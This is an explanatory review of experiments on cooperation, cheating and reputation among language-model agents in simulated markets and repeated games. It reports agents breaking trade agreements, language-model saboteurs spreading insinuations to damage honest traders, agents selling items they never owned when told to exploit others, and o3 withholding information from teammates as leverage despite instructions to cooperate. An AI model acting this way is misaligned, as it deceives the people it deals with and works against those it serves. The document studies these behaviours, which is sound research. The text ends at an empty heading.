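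In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (2020), Ali and Miller found a broader solution for markets in which buyers pay sellers. If payment and delivery are simultaneous, both sides can cheat, and permanent shunning again achieves no more than each pair could alone. If the buyer pays first, only the seller has a reason to cheat, because a buyer who underpays gets no goods. Sellers can trust a buyer to pay regardless of what the buyer has reported about others, so the buyer gains nothing by hiding a bad experience. The market can then support as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth, even when the reports are cheap talk.

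Letting one side move first did not help in a single trade, but in a market where news spreads, first movers can reliably report second movers who cheat. This requires one group of traders who never get the chance to cheat, so it does not cover a market in which every trader sometimes owes a delivery.

Ali and Miller use eBay as an illustration. Before payments went through PayPal, both buyers and sellers could cheat, and having them rate each other failed to produce reliable reviews. Buyers also had reason to stay silent because sellers could retaliate for a complaint. Wolitzky cites evidence from 2006 and 2007 that sellers often rated buyers soon after being rated, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers.

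### Fixed neighbours without gossip

A fixed network might help cooperation by keeping the same traders together, even if nobody passes on news. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated simple programs that could signal an intention to cooperate before deciding whether to accept a loss to benefit a partner. The programs copied neighbours who had scored well and occasionally tried a strategy at random, rather than reasoning about their interests.

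When each program had about four fixed neighbours, cheap talk could sustain cooperation, because cooperators formed clusters and mostly benefited one another. When every program could meet every other, cooperation failed completely without random experimentation and rose only slightly with it. The main simulations on fixed networks used fairly mild dilemmas, in which the cost of cooperating was at most 0.3 times the net gain it created, compared with 0.5 times in the trading example.

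Rand and colleagues (2014) arranged participants in a ring network, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with fixed nearest neighbours. Cooperation lasted when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeded the number of neighbours. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*. Each agent had two, four or six neighbours, and the benefit was two, four or six times the cost. The groups had 8 or 25 agents, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

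In the larger groups, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, regardless of the number of neighbours or the benefit. GPT-4 cooperated more when it had only two neighbours, especially if the benefit was high. But in the small groups it cooperated more with randomly changing partners than with fixed ones, the opposite of what people did. Han and colleagues nevertheless write that GPT-4 tended to establish cooperation whenever the benefit-to-cost ratio was at least the number of neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with their paper's title.

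GPT-4 also reacted to how its neighbours behaved. In a separate test, the researchers gave an agent four cooperative neighbours, then replaced them with defectors in stages. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude cooperated often at first but almost stopped once three of the four were defectors.

The experiment has limited bearing on self-interested traders who talk. The agents could not send messages, and they were instructed to pretend to be human, although also to aim for as many points as possible. Each agent had to choose one action for all its neighbours, so it could not punish a defector without also withholding benefits from cooperators. Traders who can refuse one partner and deal with another do not have this problem.

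### Reputation and gossip among LLM agents

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents choose whether to keep their partners in a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and another of how others probably see the agent itself. It then decides whether to keep the link to that partner. It can also pass gossip to another agent, which rates how credible the gossip is, updates its own assessment and may cut a link as a result.

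The researchers ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. The agents started without links and played three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent promised to share the returns on another's money and could then break the promise. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds of five runs.

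| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Assessments but no gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no assessments | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Without assessments or gossip, cooperation almost disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma, even though half the agents were supposed to be altruists. When agents kept assessments of past partners, cooperation rose to 0.90, and gossip added only another 0.03. Gossip alone produced much less cooperation, and its results varied widely between runs. Two other models, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results in the same game. Both reached 0.95 with assessments and gossip, compared with 0.10 for Qwen3 plus and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without them.

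Most of RepuNet's effect therefore came from agents judging partners they had met. With 20 agents and repeated meetings, an agent could learn a good deal without hearing from others. The prompts may also have contributed, because asking an agent to assess its own reputation draws its attention to how its behaviour will look.

The gossip was a poor source of warnings. In the energy-saving game, Ren and colleagues classified about 90 percent of it as positive. For example, one agent told another that Isabella's view of the programme was "just remarkable". Praise can help a trader find a good partner, but the calculation above depends on bad news reaching a cheat's next partner. If victims rarely complain, an agent learns little from hearing no complaints about a stranger.

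*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of news more directly by never pairing the same two agents twice. In each round of the main game, one agent decided whether to pay a cost *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*. Each agent then switched roles and met a new partner. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

If only the recipient learns what a giver did, never giving is the only equilibrium, because the recipient cannot repay the favour. If recipients truthfully announce what happened and future givers refuse anyone reported for defecting, giving can be an equilibrium when the discount factor, which plays the role of δ, is at least *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, this threshold is again 1/3. Never giving remains an equilibrium even with these announcements.

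The researchers set the discount factor at 0.99 and told agents the game would continue indefinitely. Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave, while GPT-4o mini gave 36 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 percent. With public gossip, giving rates ranged from 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Each agent had only four chances to give in a run, so the experiment shows how cooperation began but not whether it would last.

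Incentives explain much of the reasoning models' behavior. Their cooperation generally rose with the discount factor. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, as theory predicts. Some of the ordinary chat models kept giving in that version and lost points as a result.

Zhu and colleagues also tested unreliable gossip by adding two agents who always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than these two attackers, because they compared the public reports with their own experience and gave the attackers less as the defections accumulated. When the researchers replaced the gossip messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told every agent which number meant good behaviour.

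After every decision, the experiment's prompt required the recipient to publish a message that everyone could read from then on, instead of leaving victims to report what happened. The recipient could lie or soften the story, but it could not keep quiet and exploit the next partner's ignorance, as Bob did with Carol.

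## What happened when LLM traders could talk but not enforce?

In Ng and Shen's marketplace, agents that could talk but not enforce anything kept trading for all 200 rounds. Their earnings declined as the researchers added cheats. Three of the seven markets with extra rules did better than the talk-only market, and four did worse.

### How the marketplace worked

Ng and Shen ran 18 agents on the language model DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods. Each agent could make one good and could use only the other two. As in the earlier example, each good cost its maker 1 point and was worth 3 points to an agent who could use it.

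Each round, agents could send private messages to their seven to nine neighbours, post public messages, produce goods and propose trades. The agent receiving a proposal could accept it, reject it, or take the offered goods and give nothing back. The prompt listed all three options and explained the effect of the last one, so agents did not have to discover that they could cheat.

The responder therefore chose after the proposer had committed its goods, which would encourage cheating in a single exchange. But these agents traded repeatedly, and each agent's prompt included a lifetime summary of its dealings with every partner, details of its trades over the last five rounds, and the messages it had just received.

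Only the original 18 agents traded in the first fifty rounds. Ng and Shen then added four planted defectors at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151, bringing the defectors they had planted to 16 of the 34 traders. The planted defectors followed fixed rules, producing goods only to attract trades and never delivering them. Ng and Shen call the original 18 "honest agents", although these agents were self-interested and free to cheat throughout. Their main measure is the average cumulative points per original agent.

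### How much a cheat could gain

A responder that cheats receives the same goods as one that delivers, so it gains only the unit it keeps. The value of that unit depends on what else the responder can do with it.

If the responder cheats before making anything, it saves the production cost of 1 point, as in the two-trader example. If it has already made the unit, that point is spent, but it can offer the unit to another neighbour in the same round. This also saves 1 point, because it doesn't have to make a new unit. If it could not have made another unit in time, the kept unit might bring in an extra good worth 3.

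Keeping the unit for the next round is much less attractive. Agents lose 20 percent of everything they hold at the start of each round, and a single unit spoils completely, so a responder with one unit left over and nobody else to offer it to gains nothing by cheating. An agent that keeps five units still has four in the next round, which saves it 4 points of production, or 0.8 points per unit kept.

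Suppose cheating gains *g* points per unit and ends a partnership worth 2 points per unit in every later round. A trader then does at least as well by being honest when δ ≥ *g*/(2 + *g*). The threshold is 1/3 if the kept unit is worth 1 point and 0.29 if it is worth 0.8. If the unit is worthless to the trader who keeps it, a trader who values future rounds at all should deliver it.

Spoilage could therefore make this market an easier test of honesty than the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt also advised agents to produce and trade within the same round. An agent that produced goods before looking for buyers would often have gained little by keeping them, while one that answered offers before producing would have faced the full temptation to cheat.

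### Eight sets of rules

Ng and Shen ran the market under eight conditions, all with free messaging. One was the talk-only market. The other seven each added something:

- **Global reputation:** agents could see public scores for other traders.
- **Network rewiring:** agents could see the scores, cut links to cheats and request links to other traders.
- **Contracting:** two agents could sign a contract with a penalty for breaking it.
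- **Mediation:** each side could hand a trade to a neutral party at no charge. If both did, the goods changed hands simultaneously and neither could cheat.
- **Governance:** software watched for frequent cheating, repeated cheating of the same partner, low production and too few completed trades. It issued warnings, then fines of 2 to 6 points, then a three-round suspension.
- **Costly sanctions:** an agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another agent.
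- **Judicial:** a victim could pay 1 point to file a complaint. A guilty defendant paid 5 points and the victim received 3, while a false or invalid complaint cost the filer a further 2.

| Market | First 50 rounds (no planted defectors) | Last 50 rounds (16 planted defectors) | Change | Total over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | +13% | 1556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 336 | −1% | 1352 |
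| Governance | 318 | 319 | 0% | 1288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | −11% | 1209 |
| Contracting | 271 | 287 | +6% | 1130 |
| Global reputation | 283 | 256 | −10% | 1105 |
| Judicial | 206 | 189 | −8% | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | −15% | 685 |

The first fifty rounds are the best evidence of what self-interested agents do without enforcement, because all the cheating in those rounds was the agents' own choice. Agents in the talk-only market earned 318 points each in that period, the same as agents under governance and 89 percent of what agents under mediation earned. These earnings are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of a collapse.

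The talk-only market earned 310, 298 and 283 points in the next three periods. By the end, its agents were earning 5.7 points per round, down from 6.4, while agents with a mediator were earning 8.1. The case for mediation therefore grew stronger as cheats arrived, but the market without a mediator still produced most of its original gains.

### Why did some added rules do worse than talk?

Two of the four weaker markets had already earned far less than the talk-only market before any planted defectors arrived, so vulnerability to these defectors cannot fully explain the weaker results.

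Ng and Shen attribute the poor result for costly sanctions to free-riding. The punisher gives up a point, while everyone who might have dealt with the cheat later benefits, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. This explains why sanctions might not help, but not why they would do harm, because a market in which nobody punishes is the same as the talk-only market. Agents may have spent points punishing one another, or the threat of anonymous punishment may have discouraged trade.

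The explanation for the judicial market has the same gap. Ng and Shen write that fees and the risk of further penalties deterred complaints. The filer gains 2 points if a complaint succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so filing loses points on average unless the chance of winning is at least 60 percent. But a court that nobody uses takes no points from anyone, so deterrence doesn't explain why these agents earned a third less than the talk-only agents in the first fifty rounds.

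The market with contracts completed only 2,717 trades in 200 rounds, compared with 12,563 in the talk-only market. This is probably because agents had to propose, review, sign and then carry out each contract, which gave them more chances to refuse. They created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, they broke 708, or 21 percent, despite the penalty.

Agents with global reputation scores earned 11 percent less than talk-only agents in the first fifty rounds, even though the scores only gave them more information. The scores may have made agents too cautious, but ordinary variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation. If so, such variation could also explain the talk-only market's entire decline, which was no larger than this gap.

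### Why the talk-only market did not collapse

In the last fifty rounds, 16 of the 33 traders each original agent could deal with were planted defectors. If the original agents had spread one-for-one trades evenly over all 33, their average earnings per trade would have fallen from 2 points to about 0.55, a drop of 73 percent. The actual drop was 11 percent, so they must have traded mostly with partners who delivered.

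The losses per planted defector were also small. The 18 original agents together earned 630 points less in the last fifty rounds than in the first fifty, or about 0.8 points per planted defector per round. Even if theft caused the whole decline, each planted defector took, on average, less than one unit per round from the entire market.

Agents could avoid partners this way without a reputation system because they had private records. An agent that lost a unit to a newcomer would see the loss in its partner summary for the rest of the run, and could refuse the newcomer's later offers. It could also warn its neighbours. Ng and Shen did not run a version without the partner summary, so it is unknown how much the warnings contributed.

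The fixed network also helped, because a cheat could not keep finding new agents to cheat. If the three specialties were equally common, an agent with eight neighbours would have had only five or six who made a good it wanted. The talk-only market averaged 63 trades per round. If the original agents had made all of these with one another, each would have taken part in about seven. With trade that frequent, few useful neighbours can have been idle, so an agent that drove one away would have had trouble replacing it.

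The agents also did not know which round would be the last. The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the current round number but no total, so an agent could not reason backwards from round 200. The prompt in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) did reveal when the game would end. Over ten rounds, three agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet negotiated swaps and then decided privately whether to honour them. Each agent received 15 units of its own resource every round. A single unit was worth 1 point, while a set of three different resources was worth 9.

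The agents began with small swaps and made larger ones as trust grew. The median value of an exchange rose from 3.83 in the early rounds to 6.00 in the middle ones. Broken commitments increased near the end, when the agents had little future trade left to protect.

The prompt may have caused some of the late cheating. It displayed the round as "Round t of T" and included a note that past games had shown "higher betrayal rates near game end". An agent could follow that hint without working out the strategy itself. The evidence on how much trade shrank is also mixed: Wang and colleagues give an example in which exchanges became smaller near the end, but the median across their experiments stayed high, at 6.50.

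Their agents did punish cheating in proportion to the harm. After a breach worth up to 5 points, the victim cut its later exchanges with the offender by 33 percent. The cut was 65 percent for breaches worth 5 to 10 points and 97 percent for larger ones. An agent that responds this way can limit its losses using only its own experience. Ng and Shen's agents had the information to do the same and much more time to use it.

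### How far the comparison can be trusted

Ng and Shen ran each condition once. The talk-only market finished 79 points behind the governance market and 79 ahead of the contracting market, and a second run could easily reverse either result. It finished 347 points behind the mediation market and led the judicial and sanctions markets by 357 and 524 points. These larger gaps are more likely to hold up, but a single run is not enough to estimate how likely.

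A later set of mediation runs suggests that the variation could be large. Ng and Shen replaced the simple planted defectors with ones controlled by a language model and tried six versions of the instructions. The first version was supposed to harm the market, but the original agents' total rose by 14 percent, from 1556 to 1773. Ng and Shen suggest that the inexperienced defectors acted as extra trading partners. Chance could also explain the rise, and repeated runs would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

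In the talk-only market, earnings fell in each period as the number of planted defectors rose, which is better evidence than a single difference in earnings between two markets. But the researchers added defectors on a fixed schedule and had no 200-round run without them, so some of the decline might have happened anyway, for instance if the original agents had gradually learned to cheat one another.

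All eight markets allowed messages, so the experiment cannot measure what talk contributed. A market without messages might have earned the same 318 points in the first fifty rounds, or far fewer. Ng and Shen cite Tewolde and colleagues for the claim that communication is not enough, but the baseline in that work was a one-shot game without messages. The marketplace experiment tests whether particular rules improve on talk combined with memory and repeated dealing.

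The paper's text also gives no defection rate for the talk-only market. In the market with mediation, agents handed 57.8 percent of trades to the mediator and carried out the rest directly. The defection rate in the direct trades was 0.0 percent, even though nothing prevented cheating in them. Ng and Shen suggest that having a mediator available deterred it. Agents may also have traded directly only with partners they already trusted. Without a matching figure for the talk-only market, readers cannot tell whether the mediator reduced cheating among the original agents or whether they were already delivering what they had agreed to trade.

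Seven trades per round would have earned each talk-only agent 14 points if all had been honoured one-for-one, but the average over the whole run was 6. Mediation had only 8,330 trades, or between four and five per original agent per round. At 2 points each, those would have earned each agent 9.3 points per round, and the actual average was 7.8. Agents therefore earned much more per trade under mediation, as one would expect if more of the talk-only trades ended in cheating.

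But agents may also have lost points by making goods that spoiled before anyone took them, or by accepting goods they did not need. The planted defectors may account for many of the recorded trades. Trades also varied in size. By the same calculation, agents in the contracting market should have earned 3 points per round, but they earned 5.7, so their typical trade must have involved more than one unit.

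Agents with a mediator also had the advantage of a prompt that described handing over a trade to the mediator as their strongest protection and recommended it when a partner had a history of cheating. The talk-only agents received no comparable advice about whom to avoid. This warning might account for some of the 29 percent difference between the two totals. Ng and Shen could have tested that by giving the warning to both groups.

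### Messages that did damage

The planted defectors in the main comparison followed fixed rules and had little ability to persuade other agents. In the later mediation runs, the language-model saboteurs could lie, and the most damaging version reduced the original agents' total by 13.3 percent, to 1350. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents traded with each other 1,367 times, 28.5 percent less than the 1,912 times they did with the simple defectors present.

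The saboteurs achieved this partly by insinuating that honest traders had bad motives. An agent could check in the public record whether a trade had taken place, but not why a partner had made it or what that partner intended to do next. Vaguer disinformation did less harm. Like the false accusations described earlier, the insinuations damaged honest traders' reputations however they behaved.

The same saboteurs also made hundreds of offers they would not honour, which used up the honest agents' goods and attention. The experiment did not separate the two tactics, so the messages may have caused only some of the lost trade. Ng and Shen tested the saboteurs only under mediation. In a talk-only market, two agents that had come to doubt each other would have had no neutral party to complete the trade, so the damage might have been greater.

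### A market where payment was partly voluntary

In *When Agent Markets Arrive*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market called Diagon in which agents traded work instead of goods. Its 25 agents ran on five small or inexpensive models from different companies. Each agent received two tasks per round, such as writing code or searching a database, and had to hire another agent to do them. Other agents bid by naming a price and describing how they would do the work. The buyer chose a bid, inspected the result and decided how much of the price to pay, with a minimum of half.

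A buyer with no interest in future trade would always pay half the price. In three 24-round runs of the basic market, buyers paid an average of 98 percent for work that passed every check and 59 percent for work that failed completely. They based payment mostly on quality, even though they could have kept up to half the price of good work.

Buyers underpaid for some adequate work, which Liu and colleagues define as work that scored at least 50 percent. Buyers paid less than 95 percent of the price for 14 percent of these results. That figure probably overstates how often buyers cheated, since a buyer might reasonably hold back some of the price for work that was only 60 percent correct. Buyers also found it hard to judge work of middling quality.

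Two features gave buyers a selfish reason to pay. The first was a visible payment history. A bidder could see what share of the agreed price a buyer had paid on average, and a buyer could see how often a bidder had received less than full payment. Agents with better records tended to end up wealthier (correlation 0.44). But each reduced payment counted against both parties, so a buyer that refused to pay in full for worthless work looked the same as one that had cheated a good worker.

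Repeated trade also gave agents a reason not to underpay. Every agent both hired and worked, and many pairs came to hire each other, so an agent that underpaid a partner could expect to lose a customer as well as a worker. If agents had picked partners at random, about 8 percent of trading links would have run in both directions. All five groups of models were far above that level, and agents running on DeepSeek's model reached about 65 percent.

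Liu and colleagues did not run the market without payment histories, so their results fit the theory but do not isolate the cause. Their agents also had neutral instructions by default and may have paid for good work because it seemed fair. The comparison with agents who did all their own tasks does not isolate the cause either. Those agents earned in proportion to the quality of their work, whereas a buyer in the market collected the client's full reward even if the worker failed. That rule would have made the traders richer even if hiring had not improved the work.

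One variation suggests that more information does not always help trade. When agents could see which company's model a partner ran on, the share of trades between different models fell from 86 to 67 percent. Random matching would give about 83 percent, so agents had started to favour partners that ran on the same company's model as they did. They could not tell from the label whether a particular partner paid its bills. Liu and colleagues ran this version only once.

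### Ratings that missed the cheating

Records protect traders only if cheating shows up in them. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, free messaging and public ratings. A seller could accept several offers for the same item, because the platform did not reserve it for the first buyer. The researchers ran three such markets for 30 simulated days, then had a model they wanted to test control 20 agents in each market for another week.

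The tested agents had instructions to describe goods truthfully and list only what they owned. Even so, 141 of their 916 agreed sales (15.4 percent) went through on the platform although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. All five models sometimes promised the same item to more than one buyer. These agents were not trying to maximise their own payoff at others' expense, and poor bookkeeping may explain some of the failures.

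When the researchers told the tested agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 percent. The increase varied greatly by model. The share for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9 to 55.5 percent, while the share for its newer GPT-5.5 rose only from 13.1 to 16.2 percent. Average weekly earnings across the five models rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never owned.

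Messages and ratings did not make this cheating unprofitable. One likely reason is that the simulation did not cover what happened after goods changed hands, so a buyer could confirm a purchase and never learn that the item was missing. Such a buyer could not report the fraud or know to refuse the seller next time. Ng and Shen's agents, by contrast, could see each loss in their own trading records.

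Wang and colleagues also recalculated earnings assuming that any inspection before payment would reveal a missing or misdescribed item and lead the buyer to refuse it. Under that assumption, agents told to exploit others earned $18.18 per week, compared with $17.65 for those with ordinary instructions.

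## How often do LLM agents defect in repeated games?

Recent language models almost always defect in a one-shot dilemma when researchers tell them to maximise their own points. They cooperate much more when they play the same partner repeatedly, even if they cannot talk. Experiments without messages can isolate the effect of repeated dealing, which Ng and Shen's markets could not.

### Six models and four dilemmas

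In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on the same dilemmas under different rules: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The prompt gave the payoffs and used neutral labels such as "A0" for the actions. The model then chose a probability for each action, and software used those probabilities to pick one at random.

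One game was the prisoner's dilemma, which gave each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 3 points, and the other got 0. Another was the three-player public goods game described earlier.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 while the other stays at 5. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut at 4 and at 3, so rational sellers end up at 2.

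In the trust game, an investor has already put 1 point into a business and can add 4 more. The business multiplies its funds by four, and its owner decides whether to split the result equally or keep it all, without seeing the investor's choice. If the investor adds the money and the owner shares, each gets 10. If the investor adds the money and the owner keeps everything, the owner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

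In the repeated version, each round had a probability of δ = 0.8 of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each one by its chance of taking place. They ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

With fixed partners, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/4 in the traveller's dilemma, 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 5/8 for the owner in the trust game. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in all four games at δ = 0.8.

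### How much cooperation each rule produced

The table uses the earlier scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partners every round | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| New partners, with their recent records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
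| New partners, with their past partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every cooperative move adds the same amount to the group's total, so the score equals the share of cooperative moves. Models defected on 90 percent of moves in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and on 23 percent when they kept the same partner. In the repeated public goods game, they still defected on about two-thirds of moves.

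GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, accounted for most of the cooperation in the one-shot games. It cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80 percent of the time. The other five almost always defected, whether or not they were built to reason at length.

Opening moves are a more likely explanation than the value of future rounds for why some games had more cooperation than others. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, even when they were going to meet the same players again. A group that starts this way has to recover from those defections before it can begin to cooperate. The value of future rounds does not explain the differences, because the trust game needs the highest δ to sustain cooperation but had the most cooperation with fixed partners, while the traveller's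 dilemma needs the lowest δ and had little.

The two best results came from mediators and contracts, which do more than let players remember each other. A mediator moves for any player who hands over their decision, and a contract attaches payments to actions. Players proposed mediators or contracts and then voted on the proposals. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the mediator, which helps explain why mediators did worse than contracts. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies to these particular designs, and that a different reputation system might have done better.

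### Why changing partners made cooperation harder

The average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32 when agents had new partners each round, even though every agent could see how its next partner had recently behaved. A record of actions doesn't show the reasons for them. If A refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, A's next partner sees a defection and may punish A for it, which can lead to more mistaken punishments.

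The models cooperated less when they had longer records, which let an agent check whom its partner had defected against. In theory, punishment is credible only if agents have this information, so the longer records should have solved the problem. Tewolde suggests that the extra history added clutter and that agents had no agreed rule for deciding which defections were justified.

Under both reputation rules, the agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Yet they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Because the agents punished defection heavily and did little to reward cooperation, cooperation had few ways to recover.

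Changing partners did not lower agents' scores when they had nothing to gain by cheating a cooperator. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt in which the best outcome was worth 5 points. Agents averaged 4.96 with new partners whose records they could see, and 4.79 with the same partner throughout. They could evidently cooperate with strangers, so the difficulty in the other games was probably judging whether a stranger would be tempted to cheat.

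A longer expected future did not increase cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma with partners' own records visible, cooperation was 54 percent at δ = 0.7, 41 percent at 0.8 and 32 percent at 0.9. With a fixed partner it was 86, 77 and 84 percent, with no clear trend. Cooperation is an equilibrium at all three values, but a longer future ought to make it more attractive. Each figure comes from only three repetitions, so the decline may be partly chance. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern among reasoning models in their gossip experiment, where agents read a written verdict on each partner instead of a table of past moves.

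### What the models gave as their reasons

Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 categories. The most common considerations were the model's own payoff and the game's equilibrium. In the one-shot games, almost no response mentioned trust or the common good.

When the games were repeated, the models wrote much more about whether to trust a partner and how to influence its later moves. The models, mainly Claude and Gemini, occasionally mentioned reciprocity with fixed partners, but never with changing ones. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58 percent of the reasoning under the reputation rules. This is what one would expect of self-interested players who cooperate because it benefits them and find it hard to tell whether cooperating with a stranger will.

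A model's written reasoning may not be what caused its choice. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was always better but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Models told to maximise their points may also explain their decisions in those terms, whatever led to them.

### When better-scoring models replace worse ones

Users may switch to whichever agent earns the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of all six models and repeatedly increased the share of the higher-earning ones. After 1,000 steps, the average score in the one-shot games had fallen from 0.07 to 0.02. GPT-4o lost out whenever it cooperated, so its share shrank and the others had no model left to exploit.

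With fixed partners, the same process raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99. A model that provokes retaliation earns less over a repeated game than one that settles into cooperation. As the cooperative models become more common, they meet each other more often and their advantage grows. Mediation and contracts both scored 1.00 after rounding.

The calculation only changes the proportions of six existing models, so it cannot produce a new one that cooperates until its partner stops guarding against defection and then cheats. It also could not cover the reputation rules, under which an agent's score depended on a group of changing partners. The calculation is therefore good evidence that cooperation can beat the kinds of defection these models already practise, but weaker evidence about a market in which developers compete to build agents that cheat more effectively.

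### Free-riding by reasoning models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a sharp difference between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and ordinary chat models. Seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a pot. The pot grew by 60 percent before the group's members shared it equally. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. But if everyone contributed all their tokens, each received 32 from the pot, compared with the 20 it started with.

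Before contributing, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. The agents could not send messages, and their labels changed every round, so they could not track one another's past behavior.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
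| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1-mini agents contributed less and less until they gave nothing. They mostly chose the group without punishments, and one explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama agents more often argued that a large contribution would raise the group's earnings or encourage others to give.

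The reasoning models varied widely, though. With medium reasoning, o3-mini never free-rode by this definition and kept giving about half its tokens. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each, while the others are averages of five runs. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in that company's training could explain their difference from the other models.

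Gradual collapse is not typical of later models either. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a public goods game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

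Self-interest cannot explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a simulated workplace and prompted ten copies of a model to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue. The agents had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each of which required four pieces of information that other agents might hold. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, so it lost nothing by helping.

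A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 percent, and OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Across the eight models, general capability had almost no correlation with the result (0.16), so the experiment does not show that more capable models cooperate less.

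The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, which shows that it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made all the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15 percent.

This test is less clear for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 to 17 percent when software made the requests. But it had answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary version, so it may have struggled with the many automatic requests rather than deliberately withholding information.

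There is stronger evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. About 39 percent of its private notes explicitly discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It treated a shared project as a trading game, in which an agent gives only when it gets something back.

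When agents earned a small bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best policy, including an instruction to send whatever others requested, raised it by 83 percent. Yadav and colleagues therefore show that agents with no temptation to cheat may still need a private incentive to help, even when they have already been instructed to.

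### Agents that learned to hold back

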